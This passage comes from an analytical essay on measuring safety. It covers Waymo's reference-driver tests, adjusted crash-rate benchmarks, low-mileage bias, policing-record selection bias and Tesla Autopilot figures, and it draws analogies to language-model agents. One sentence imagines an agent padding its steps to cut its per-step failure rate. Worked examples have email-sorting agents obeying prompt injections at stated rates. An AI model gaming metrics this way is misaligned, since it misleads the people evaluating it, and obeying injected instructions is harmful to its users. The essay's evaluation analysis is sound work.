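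A change between two software releases shows a weakness in the pass mark. The older release braked lightly for certain crossing pedestrians and passed close to them. The newer one braked earlier and harder, but had more simulated collisions in that group. However, the change in approach also altered when NIEON began its manoeuvres, and the new release was only one collision worse when measured against NIEON. It still met the standard, and Waymo accepted it as the more cautious driver.

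The moving benchmark probably helped Waymo decide sensibly here. But it would also move for a release that approached pedestrians too fast. NIEON would take over at the higher speed and also crash more often, so the release could pass while causing more collisions than its predecessor. Kusano and colleagues compare each release with the previous one, which could reveal such a change, but the formal pass mark does not require any particular approach speed.

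### ReD, the 2026 reference driver

In 2026 Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD, short for Reference Driver. Applying NIEON requires people to mark when a danger first appears in a scenario and when it has become obvious. ReD needs no such marking, so testers could apply it automatically to thousands of scenarios. ReD also chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both, whereas for NIEON the testers simulate each option separately and use the one with the best outcome.

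*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) explains the research model behind it. The simulated driver has a plan and expects other people to follow the rules of the road. At each moment it predicts how the scene could develop and calculates how badly its plan fits those predictions. This misfit, which the researchers call surprise, adds up over time. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver discards the plan and looks for one with a better expected outcome, with no collision, enough room around the car and little harsh braking. The driver therefore responds faster to an oncoming car that swerves across the centre line than to one that drifts slightly.

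The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the lane. They then ran a fairly demanding check by trying the same parameters, without adjustment, on a third situation, in which a car fails to give way at a junction. They report that the model closely reproduced what people did in a driving simulator.

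Waymo adds that ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. If it does this well, it could remove the main limitation of NIEON, since testers could let ReD drive the whole approach and compare its speed and position with those of the car being tested. Scanlon and colleagues had asked for such a model. But all three situations in the published evaluation begin with another vehicle doing something dangerous, so they test whether the model reacts like a person, but not whether it would slow down like a careful person on a street where nothing has happened yet.

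### What staged conflicts can and cannot establish

The best argument for starting with the hazard is still that serious crashes are too rare to measure by ordinary driving. The 2021 study cites estimates that measuring the rate of deaths would take more than 10 billion miles, and developers replace the software long before any one version could cover that distance. In simulation, they can run a new version through a library of 13,000 emergencies in a few weeks without endangering anyone.

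Staged tests are also repeatable. When Waymo ran the same software through its programme about ten times, the share of scenarios in a group that ended in a collision nearly always varied by 1.5 percentage points or less, or 0.6 points for collisions likely to cause serious injury. If a new release raises the share by clearly more than that, the software has probably got worse, whereas worse results over a month on public roads might be due to the weather. Waymo also re-stages about 70 scenarios on a test track before each new launch to check that the simulator does not overstate how well the car performs.

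A clear pass mark also matters, because some collisions are unavoidable for any driver and a collision count alone does not show whether a car should have done better. With NIEON, a tester can show that in a particular case an attentive driver would have stopped in time.

These tests don't yield a crash rate, and their scenarios may not match the conflicts an automated car would face. Scanlon and colleagues point out that people may misread an automated car's intentions and so create conflicts that no human driver has faced. Other conflicts may disappear. For example, a driver who turned left in front of a speeding car might not have done so if that car had kept to the speed limit.

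A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows why a test's starting point matters. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old who was crossing in a school zone at about 8:30 on a January morning. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

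The comparison supports the claim that the car reacted faster than a person would have. But "this same situation" includes the car's speed of 17 mph. A driver who had already slowed to 10 mph could not have hit the child at 14, even without braking further. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the comparison should include how a careful driver would have responded to the surroundings. Federal investigators described a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Koopman also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

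That does not prove that a careful human would have driven more slowly on that street. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) quotes federal investigators as planning to examine how the software is meant to behave as it approaches and drives around schools, especially at drop-off and pick-up times. Replaying the last second before the impact cannot show whether a careful human would have approached differently. That would require measuring how fast careful drivers pass that school in the morning, and how often they and Waymo's cars have to brake hard for a child.

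## Rates per mile and what adjusting them removes

A fleet that already carries passengers has a crash rate, which staged tests cannot provide. Analysts count the fleet's crashes, divide by the miles it has driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. The count includes every crash, however the car got into the situation, so the rate reflects exposure as well as handling. How much of the exposure it reflects depends on the unit analysts divide by and what they adjust for afterwards.

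### Miles, hours, trips and encounters

Suppose a taxi fleet completes 10 million trips in a year. Its cars drive 50 million miles with passengers and 25 million empty, and have 30 crashes. That is 0.4 crashes per million miles, or 3 per million trips. The next year the cars make the same trips but drive 25 million more empty miles while waiting for customers, and have 5 more crashes. The rate per mile falls to 0.35 and the rate per trip rises to 3.5. The fleet crashed more often while providing the same service, but it would look safer to anyone who considered only the rate per mile.

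Robotaxis often drive empty. Streetsblog USA (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time empty than Uber and Lyft cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, and the Waymo car was empty in 31 of them. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so empty miles lower the injury rate per mile without any improvement in driving. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its cars have about as large an advantage in airbag crashes as in injury crashes.

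The choice of unit also matters for route planning. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, human drivers in the 50 largest US urban areas have fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways. At those rates, a freeway detour lowers the risk of a fatal crash only if it is less than 2.3 times as long as the direct route on surface streets. A planner judged by its rate per mile would score better by taking the detour, however long it was.

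A rate per hour has a similar weakness, since it can fall just because trips take longer. A rate per encounter is the handling failure rate again, so an agent gets no credit for avoiding hazards. A language-model agent that takes twenty steps where ten would do can likewise halve its failures per step while failing in just as many tasks. It is safer to divide by something the agent cannot pad, such as tasks completed or, for a taxi, the shortest distance between the pick-up point and the destination.

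Analysts can also go wrong by comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company that counts its own crashed vehicles has to compare its rate with the second figure. If it used the first, a fleet that crashed as often as the average driver would seem to crash more than 70% more often.

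Calculating a crash rate per mile requires mileage data. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies publish only some of theirs or none, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise or Zoox. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. But the share of a company's crashes that are rear-end can fall either because it has fewer rear-end crashes or because it has more crashes of other kinds.

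### Direct standardisation

Dividing by miles does not make two groups' rates comparable if one group drives in more dangerous conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about Waymo's early comparisons, whose validity depends on geography and operating conditions as well as miles.

Statisticians faced this problem with death rates long before anyone considered it for cars. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes an exchange in London in the winter of 1843–44. Chadwick had compared the health of different districts by the average age at which people died. Neison, an actuary, objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages, so a district full of young families would have a low average age at death, and look unhealthy, merely because few old people lived there. He recalculated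 each district's figure as if its population had the same mix of ages as London's.

The method is now called *direct standardisation*. It keeps a group's own rate under each condition but combines the rates using a different mix of conditions:

standardised rate = Σ over conditions (share of the condition in the chosen mix × the group's rate under that condition)

Evaluations of robotaxis adjust human drivers' crash rates to match the fleet's mix of driving. The result is an *adjusted benchmark*, an estimate of how often people would crash if they drove where and when the fleet drives.

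In an invented example, humans crash once per million miles by day and three times per million by night. They do 90% of their driving by day, so their overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A robotaxi fleet does 60% of its driving by day. At human crash rates, that mix would give 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. If the fleet has 0.36 crashes per million miles, its rate is 70% below the unadjusted benchmark of 1.2 and 80% below the adjusted benchmark of 1.8.

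The calculation requires human crashes and miles for each condition, but only the total number of crashes for the fleet, which is convenient when a fleet has had few crashes. It also gives each fleet its own benchmark, so if one company reports 80% and another 75%, the figures alone do not show which has the safer cars.

### Waymo's adjusted benchmarks

Waymo started with a benchmark that matched human and robotaxi driving by county, road type and vehicle type. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues built it from police reports and government mileage estimates (*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, 2023). It treated all surface streets in a county alike, although some are far more dangerous than others.

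Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, added an adjustment for place. They divided the three counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres, calculated a human crash rate for each, and weighted the cells by 21.9 million miles of driverless Waymo driving. For San Francisco they also made a separate adjustment for time of day. The table gives the factor by which each adjustment multiplied the human crash rate:

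| Type of crash | Place, San Francisco | Place, Phoenix | Place, Los Angeles | Time of day, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Most of the factors are above 1, which means the fleet drove more than people do in places and at times where people crash often. The figures for deaths are too uncertain to show much. In San Francisco, for example, the 90% interval for the place factor runs from 0.88 to 1.34.

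The factor also changed as the service grew. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and the factor was then below 1. It rose above 1 as the cars moved into the busier north-east of the city. An unadjusted comparison would therefore have overstated the early fleet's safety and understated the later fleet's.

Chen and colleagues could not adjust for place and time together, because the official mileage data give only an annual average for each road. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues filled this gap in *Do time of day and day of week matter* (2026), using hourly traffic volumes from the data company Inrix. Their study covered 127 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to September 2025. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average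 on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends, depending on the type of crash. People driving where and when the fleet did would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population.

| Type of crash | Waymo against the adjusted benchmark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Airbag deployment | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious injury or death | −90% | −78% to −100% |

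Working backwards from these figures gives a rough unadjusted comparison. If the fleet's injury-crash rate is 18% of the adjusted benchmark, it is 25% to 31% of the unadjusted one, a reduction of 69% to 75% instead of 82%. The adjustment makes the fleet look better, but the fleet's rate is well below the benchmark even without it.

Most of the adjustment probably comes from where the miles are driven rather than when. Only 1.5% of human mileage falls between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo puts its own share at about four times that. Moving the extra 4.5% of miles to hours with four times the average crash rate would raise the benchmark by only about 14%. Late-evening driving adds something to that.

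The night figures also mix the hazards on the road with how well drivers handle them. Waymo attributes the dangers of the night to darkness, fatigue and impaired driving. Drunk drivers endanger every car on the road, and the fleet encounters more of them by working late. But the human crash rate at 2 a.m. is also high because many of the human drivers are drunk or tired themselves, which is a matter of handling. Part of the fleet's credit for night driving therefore comes from being sober. That is fair when the alternative is the average driver on the road at that hour, but less so when it is a sober taxi driver. Waymo says that no public data exist for a benchmark of taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Using one could change the results considerably, since 189 of the 359 injury crashes that the company calculates it avoided over the 127 million miles would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

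Waymo's latest published totals cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 82% fewer airbag crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The last figure corresponds to about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. These totals are adjusted for place but not for time, and they leave out freeways.

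### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's own researchers wrote all of these studies. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the 2026 study after peer review. Waymo also publishes its crash list and its mileage for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the adjustment for place.

Teoh and colleagues provide the most useful outside check. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval, 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. They had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and they did not adjust for the time of day or for the streets within an urban area. The study therefore supports the claim that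 the fleet crashes less often than human drivers, but it does not test the adjustments.

San Francisco shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of only 35% there. It compares Waymo's 1.56 crashes per million miles with a human rate of 2.40 for the whole urban area, which extends well beyond the city. Chen and colleagues had found a human rate of 5.86 for San Francisco County alone, and 8.08 after adjusting for place. Against those benchmarks, the same Waymo rate would be a reduction of 73% or 81%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different years and selected crashes differently.

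A journalist read 78 reports of crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag for Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. That review checked what happened in the crashes but not the benchmark. Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, is quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He said Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions about the current ones from miles that earlier ones drove.

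### Imposed conditions and chosen conditions

Neison was plainly right to adjust for age, because a district cannot control how old its inhabitants are, and deaths due to their age are not evidence of bad drains. Adjusting for night driving is right for the same reason if passengers decide when they travel and the fleet has to take them.

But suppose the fleet can decline trips. In the invented example, let its cars crash 0.2 times per million miles by day and 0.6 times by night, 80% less often than humans in both cases. With 60% of its miles by day, this produces the rate of 0.36 given above. The table shows what happens if the fleet keeps the same skill but changes its hours:

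| Miles by day / by night | Fleet's crash rate | Against the unadjusted benchmark of 1.2 | Adjusted benchmark | Against the adjusted benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.20 | −83% | 1.0 | −80% |
| 60 / 40 | 0.36 | −70% | 1.8 | −80% |
| 0 / 100 | 0.60 | −50% | 3.0 | −80% |

A fleet that stops driving at night cuts its crash rate by 44%, from 0.36 to 0.20. Its benchmark also drops, to 1.0, so the adjusted comparison doesn't reflect the benefit of declining night trips. A fleet that seeks out night work has three times the crash rate of one that drives only by day, and the adjusted comparison leaves out that increase too. The adjustment removes the effect of a fleet's choices about its exposure, so the comparison measures only how well the fleet handles the trips it takes.

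Analysts should therefore adjust for a condition if it would have been the same whichever agent had done the job, and leave it alone if it results from the agent's own decisions. For a language-model agent that sorts email, the user's choice of mailbox is a condition to adjust for. The agent's decision to follow links in the messages is not, because an agent that opens fewer dubious pages would then lose the benefit of its caution. (An analyst who only wants to know how agents cope with dubious pages can adjust for both, but the result will not be an estimate of total risk.)

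Adjusting for where people live can reverse a comparison of death rates. Keiding and Clayton reproduce figures that the Danish statistician Westergaard published in 1882 on the deaths of 341 doctors. At the death rates for Danish men of the same ages, 301 would have died, which makes the profession look 13% more dangerous than average. At the rates for the districts where the doctors lived, 392 would have died, which makes it look 13% safer. The results differ because doctors spent a third of their years in Copenhagen, where death rates were high. Westergaard regarded place of residence as a separate cause to adjust for, and he was right if the question is whether medical work is unhealthy. But a young man from the countryside who was deciding whether to become a doctor had reason to look at the national comparison, because becoming a doctor might well mean moving to Copenhagen.

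The size of the cells used in the adjustment also affects whether a fleet gets credit for choosing safer streets. If a robotaxi prefers a quiet street to a dangerous one in the same cell, the human rate for that cell is an average over both streets, so the fleet keeps the credit for its choice. If the car avoids a dangerous neighbourhood by driving through other cells, the benchmark falls and the fleet loses that credit. Chen and colleagues treat the coarseness of their cells as a limitation because it can hide real differences in conditions. That is true of conditions imposed on the car, but coarse cells are an advantage for evaluating its choice of streets. If analysts could narrow the slices down to the moment when a pedestrian steps into the road, they would be comparing only how drivers respond to the pedestrian, which would be a hazard-conditioned test with data from real traffic.

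A fleet sometimes keeps credit for avoiding risky conditions only because the data needed to adjust for them are missing. Waymo's cars, unlike people, do not drive in fog, rain or blowing sand above certain thresholds. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for this because nobody records how many miles people drive in such weather. The benchmark therefore still includes human crashes in those conditions, although they were rare in the areas the study covered.

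### Who chooses a robotaxi's miles

Applying the rule to a real fleet is difficult because several parties share the decisions. The rider picks the start, destination and time. The company sets the service area, weather limits and types of road, and decides where empty cars wait. Within those limits, the route-planning software picks the streets. Waymo says its mix of driving "largely reflects user demand", which is a good reason to adjust for night trips but a weaker reason to adjust for everything else. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences from human driving to the staged expansion of the service as well as to demand.

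The freeway pause of November 2026 shows that the same restriction can be imposed in some places and chosen in others. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The regulator's ban applied only to the two California areas. Waymo itself chose to stop the rides in the other three, as it had in May. Potter reports that after the May pause the company filed a recall describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones.

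The route-planning software could no longer pick a freeway in any of the five areas, so the restriction was imposed on it in all of them. Someone comparing Waymo's planner with a competitor's should adjust for that. Waymo as a company chose the restriction in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, though it was imposed in California. A city official in one of those three cities who wants to know how much harm the company does should count the effects of that choice, good or bad.

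The pause could make travel safer or more dangerous overall. It keeps the cars out of freeway work zones, but many of the trips will continue on surface streets. At the human rates quoted earlier, replacing 10 miles of freeway with 7 miles of surface street raises the expected number of fatal crashes by 61%. This does not show that the pause was a mistake, because Waymo's cars may not follow the human pattern and the regulator had specific reasons to think them dangerous on freeways. Waymo's published comparison cannot settle the question, because it leaves out freeway miles and, for surface streets, uses a benchmark that changes with where the cars drive. Sataua quotes the company as saying that the incidents behind the ban involved no collisions. If so, they would not appear in any crash rate either.

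A better comparison would adjust for the trips riders request, not the miles the cars drive. For each requested start, destination and time, an analyst would estimate the crash risk for an ordinary driver taking a usual route, then add up these estimates and compare the total with the fleet's crashes. Choosing safer routes would then improve the fleet's result, and needless empty driving would worsen it. If the data included requests the company declined, the analyst could decide separately how to treat them. Waymo publishes its mileage by cell but no list of requests, so outsiders cannot make this calculation.

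### The low-mileage bias

Research on older drivers shows that careful choices can even make a rate per mile worse. Older drivers have a high crash rate per mile, which authorities in many countries have used to justify regular licence renewals for them. In 1991 Janke pointed out that people who drive little have more crashes per mile at any age, and that older people tend to drive little. She warned licensing authorities not to be too alarmed by the figures. The usual explanation for the difference is that low-mileage drivers drive mostly on congested city streets, while high-mileage drivers cover much of their distance on freeways.

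Langford, Methorst and Hakamies-Blomqvist tested the idea in 2006 by comparing drivers who covered similar distances each year. In that comparison, most drivers aged 75 and over were safer than drivers of other ages. Crash involvement rose with age only among low-mileage drivers, who made up just over a tenth of the older drivers surveyed.

These results relied on drivers' own reports of their mileage and crashes. Staplin, Gish and Joyce (2008) objected that self-reported distances can be inaccurate, and errors in mileage alone can produce the same pattern. A woman who drives 6,000 miles a year but reports 3,000 ends up in the low-mileage group with twice her true crash rate, while a man who overstates his mileage ends up in the high-mileage group with a rate that is too low. Road type may not explain the pattern everywhere either. *Are rural older drivers subject to low-mileage bias?* (Hanson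 and Hildebrand, 2011) found that older rural drivers spent more time on urban streets the more they drove, and concluded that the bias may not exist for them.

Evidence also suggests that some of the extra risk is real. *Findings from the Candrive/Ozcandrive study* confirms the link between low mileage and crashes in older drivers. Those who drove little also did worse on a wide range of performance measures, rated their own driving lower and felt less comfortable in difficult situations. Some may drive less because they know they no longer drive well. If so, an analyst who adjusts for mileage removes some of the danger of their poor handling along with some of the benefit of their caution.

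Suppose an older driver covers 7,000 miles a year on freeways and 3,000 on surface streets, with a risk of 1 unit per freeway mile and 2.3 units per surface mile. Her yearly risk is 13,900 units, or 1.39 per mile. She then stops driving on freeways and doesn't replace those trips. Her yearly risk falls by about half, to 6,900 units, but her risk per mile rises by 65%, to 2.3. A licensing authority that looked only at crashes per mile would conclude that she had become a more dangerous driver.

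## Comparing agents that enter different hazards

Counting encounters instead of miles still allows the kind of distortion that made the older driver look more dangerous. If an agent avoids the hazards it would have handled easily, only the difficult ones remain in its record, and its handling failure rate rises even though its skill hasn't changed.

### Two agents with the same skill

Suppose two agents sort email, and each receives the same 100 messages containing a prompt injection. Eighty of the injections are crude, and either agent would obey 5% of those it opened. The other 20 are well disguised, and either agent would obey 30% of those it opened. The bold agent opens every message, while the selective agent recognises the crude ones by their subject lines and deletes them unread. Every injection an agent obeys does the same harm.

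| | Crude messages opened | Disguised messages opened | Failures | Failures per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold agent | 80 | 20 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10% |
| Selective agent | 0 | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The selective agent does 40% less harm than the bold agent, but its failure rate per encounter is three times as high. Even if it were more skilled and obeyed only 15% of the disguised injections, its failure rate would still be higher than the bold agent's 10%, although it would fail only three times and the bold agent ten.

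Avoiding hazards can also make an agent look more skilled than it is. An agent that avoids the 20 disguised messages and opens the 80 crude ones fails four times, or 5% per encounter, so it looks twice as skilled as the equally skilled bold agent. An agent that skips half of each kind fails 5 times in 50 encounters, and its rate of 10% is correct. The error therefore depends on whether the avoided hazards were easier or harder than the rest. In email, the injections that are easiest to spot without opening the message may well be the easiest to resist. On the road, an agent could avoid the harder hazards instead, if its route planner avoids the worst junctions.

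An evaluator who compares agents only on the hazards they entered introduces what statisticians call *post-treatment bias*. The "treatment" here is the choice of agent. Each agent affects which hazards it enters, so the evaluator is comparing different sets of cases. The same bias arises in medicine when a drug keeps very ill patients alive and researchers compare only survivors. The survivors in the treated group may then be in worse health, on average, than those in the untreated group, even if the drug harmed nobody.

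Direct standardisation cannot repair the email comparison. It would need the selective agent's failure rate on crude messages, and that agent never opened one.

### Hazards that both agents would enter

In 2002 the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed a way to define a fair comparison in such cases, called *principal stratification*. It sorts cases by what would happen under either treatment, whichever one the case actually received. For two agents, this gives four groups of hazards:

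| | Selective agent would open | Selective agent would not open |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold agent would open** | 20 disguised messages | 80 crude messages |
| **Bold agent would not open** | none | none |

We can compare how well two agents handle hazards only on the hazards that both would enter. In the example, these are the 20 injections, and each agent obeys 30% of them, so the comparison correctly shows equal skill. The bold agent fails on four of the 80 crude messages and the selective agent fails on none, but that is because the selective agent avoids them.

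Sorting hazards this way does not introduce the bias, because a hazard belongs to the same group whichever agent receives it. But an evaluator can rarely observe the groups. The bold agent's log lists the 100 messages it opened but does not show which 20 the selective agent would also have opened. The comparison also covers only the shared hazards, which may be few if the agents differ a lot in what they avoid.

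### Police records that begin at the stop

Research on policing has faced this problem in real records. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, studied about 5 million pedestrian stops recorded by New York police from 2003 to 2013. Earlier researchers, notably Fryer in 2019, had compared how often officers used force on stopped civilians of different races. But the records leave out everyone whom officers saw and did not stop. A stop corresponds to an opened message in the email example, and a use of force to a failure. The policing research, however, compares civilians of different races facing the same police force, while the email example compares two agents.

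An invented example shows how the missing cases matter. Officers see 100 white and 100 minority civilians in serious situations, such as a fight, and the same numbers in minor ones, such as loitering. They stop everyone in the serious situations, but only the minority civilians in the minor ones. They use force in 30% of serious stops and 10% of minor ones, whatever the person's race. That means they use force on 30 of the 100 white civilians they stop (30%) and on 40 of the 200 minority civilians they stop (20%). The rate per stop makes officers look biased against white people, yet they use force on ten more minority civilians, all in situations where they would have let a white person pass.

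For the average effect of race among stopped minority civilians, Knox and colleagues derive a correction:

corrected difference = difference per stop + ρ × rate of force among stopped white civilians

Here ρ is the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the civilian had been white. Those stops should be compared with no stop, and so with no force. In the example, ρ is 50%, and the correction turns −10 percentage points into −10 + 0.5 × 30 = +5, which is the ten extra uses of force in 200 stops.

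The stop records contain almost no information about ρ, so Knox and colleagues took its value from two earlier studies. They calculated that work by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss implies a value of 32% for Black civilians. Goel, Rao and Shroff had found that 3.8% of stops of white suspects produced evidence of the suspected crime, compared with 2.5% of stops of Black suspects in similar situations. If officers had applied the same standard to both groups, at least 34% of the stops of Black suspects would not have happened.

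The correction makes a large difference. Officers used force on Black and Hispanic civilians about 780,000 times in those years. The uncorrected comparison implies that 10% of these cases would not have occurred if the civilians had been white, and the corrected one implies 39%. For handcuffing, the uncorrected estimate is 3.9 extra cases per 1,000 stops when the civilian is Black, and the corrected estimate is at least 15.5. (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, report that a coding error put 35% in place of 32% in one table of results for Black civilians, which changes the numbers there slightly.)

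These estimates depend heavily on ρ. Going by the two published percentages, each additional 10 points of discrimination in stops adds about 9 points to the share of force that was discriminatory. The method also assumes that:

- every use of force follows a recorded stop;
- officers never stop someone only because the person is white;
- force is at least as likely in situations where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only minority civilians;
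- once the analyst has adjusted for recorded circumstances such as place and time, officers come across white and minority civilians in comparable situations.

### Replies to the police study

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, object to measuring the effect of race only among people whom officers stopped. They show that officers could discriminate against a group both in stopping people and in using force, and the average effect among stopped people could still have the opposite sign. They prefer to count from the moment an officer sees someone:

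risk ratio per sighting = risk ratio per stop × bias factor

The bias factor is the odds that a stopped person belongs to the minority, divided by the odds that a sighted person does. If minority civilians make up 80% of stops but 25% of sightings, those odds are 4 and ⅓, so the bias factor is 12. This is again the product of exposure and handling, written as a ratio between two groups.

In the New York data, the risk of force per stop was 1.29 times as high for Black civilians as for white ones. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the risk per sighting was 13.6 to 32.3 times as high, depending on the source they used for the racial mix of sightings. Nobody counts the people an officer sees, so they used general population and police-contact surveys, which they call crude approximations. They add that leaving out people's visible behaviour may have inflated the result. The range supports the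 claim that the per-stop ratio is far too low, but it doesn't establish the true value.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend using selected records to answer a narrower question. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads arrest reports and decides whom to charge. The arrests may have been discriminatory, but they happened before the prosecutor saw the file. An analyst can still measure discrimination in charging if two conditions hold. *Subset ignorability* requires, roughly, that among the arrested people the analyst can adjust for everything relevant that influenced the prosecutor and differed by race. *Overlap* requires that every kind of case include people of both races. Gaebler and colleagues concede that the police officer is a harder case, because the same officer decides both whether to stop someone and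 whether to use force.

Likewise, if a user or a dispatcher picks an agent's hazards, records that begin at the encounter can support a fair comparison of handling. If the agent picks them, the evaluator needs to know everything at the point of entry that affects the chance of failure. This information is hard to get in police work, where there is no reliable record of an officer's suspicion. It is easier to get for a language-model agent, since its developers can log all the text it read before it acted. But a complete log does not create overlap, and the selective agent in the example still has no crude messages to compare.

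Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) responded with a formal analysis of subset ignorability in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. Humphreys reports in a note, *bias both ways*, that they dismissed as "knife edge" a condition under which the bias disappears. Humphreys replies that the condition is more like a border, and that the bias can run in the opposite direction on the other side. In the email example, the border is skipping half of each kind of message, and an agent looks too bad on one side and too good on the other.

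Officers choose where to walk within their patrol area, which affects whom they encounter. The most recent reanalysis, *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026), allows for both this choice and discrimination in stops, using stops of males aged 17 to 26. With ρ at 34% or more, it finds evidence of discrimination in the use of force. The evidence stops being statistically significant if officers in the same patrol context can differ by a factor of 1.33 in their odds of encountering a minority civilian, a small difference equivalent to a 50% chance for one officer and 57% for another. At least 77% of the encounters took place in areas where the mix of residents would allow a difference that large.

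Leavitt and colleagues stress that this fragility is not evidence that discrimination is absent, and they did not measure whether officers' paths differ that much. The result suggests that evaluators of agents could also be misled if they correct for only one choice. A browsing agent first picks a website, then a page, then a link. If evaluators adjust only for the links it clicked, its choice of website still affects the comparison.

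### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers a Tesla and controls its speed while a human supervises. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the distance its cars travelled per crash, counting crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) analysed eleven of these reports, up to March 2021. On average, cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on.

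But drivers mostly used Autopilot on freeways. Goodall used a study that followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, for about 323,000 miles. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, made up 93% of the Autopilot miles and 30% of the manual ones. In a separate study of 3,500 American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall assumed that this ratio held for Teslas with and without Autopilot, worked out the crash rate for each type of road, and combined the rates, weighting them by the general mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads.

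For the first quarter of 2021, the calculation gives these rates per 100 million miles:

| | Autopilot | Manual driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported | 23.9 | 48.8 | −51% |
| Implied rate on freeways | 22 | 29 | −22% |
| Implied rate on other roads | 45 | 57 | −22% |
| Adjusted to the general mix | 38.6 | 49.5 | −22% |

Over all eleven quarters, the average advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. It also became inconsistent across quarters, ranging from 32% fewer crashes to 9% more.

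Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners are concentrated between the ages of 50 and 70, when drivers have relatively few crashes, and reweighting to the ages of all American drivers raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment matters for comparing Teslas with other cars, but it did not contribute to the drop from 43% to 10%, because Goodall used the same owner ages for driving with and without Autopilot.

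Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from where people switched the system on. Because the human driver made that choice, a comparison of how well Autopilot drives should adjust for road type. The remaining 10% is too uncertain to credit to the software. Only 7% of Autopilot's miles were off freeways, so its rate there comes almost entirely from the assumed ratio of 2.01. Drivers also choose when to use Autopilot within a freeway trip. Goodall notes that they often switch it off to change lanes or prepare to exit, when crashes are more likely. Tesla counts crashes that happen within five seconds of switching off, which partly corrects for this.

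The 43% and the 10% both describe Tesla's figures as first published. Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 and replaced the old categories, according to Goodall (2023) in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*.

### Remedies and what they assume

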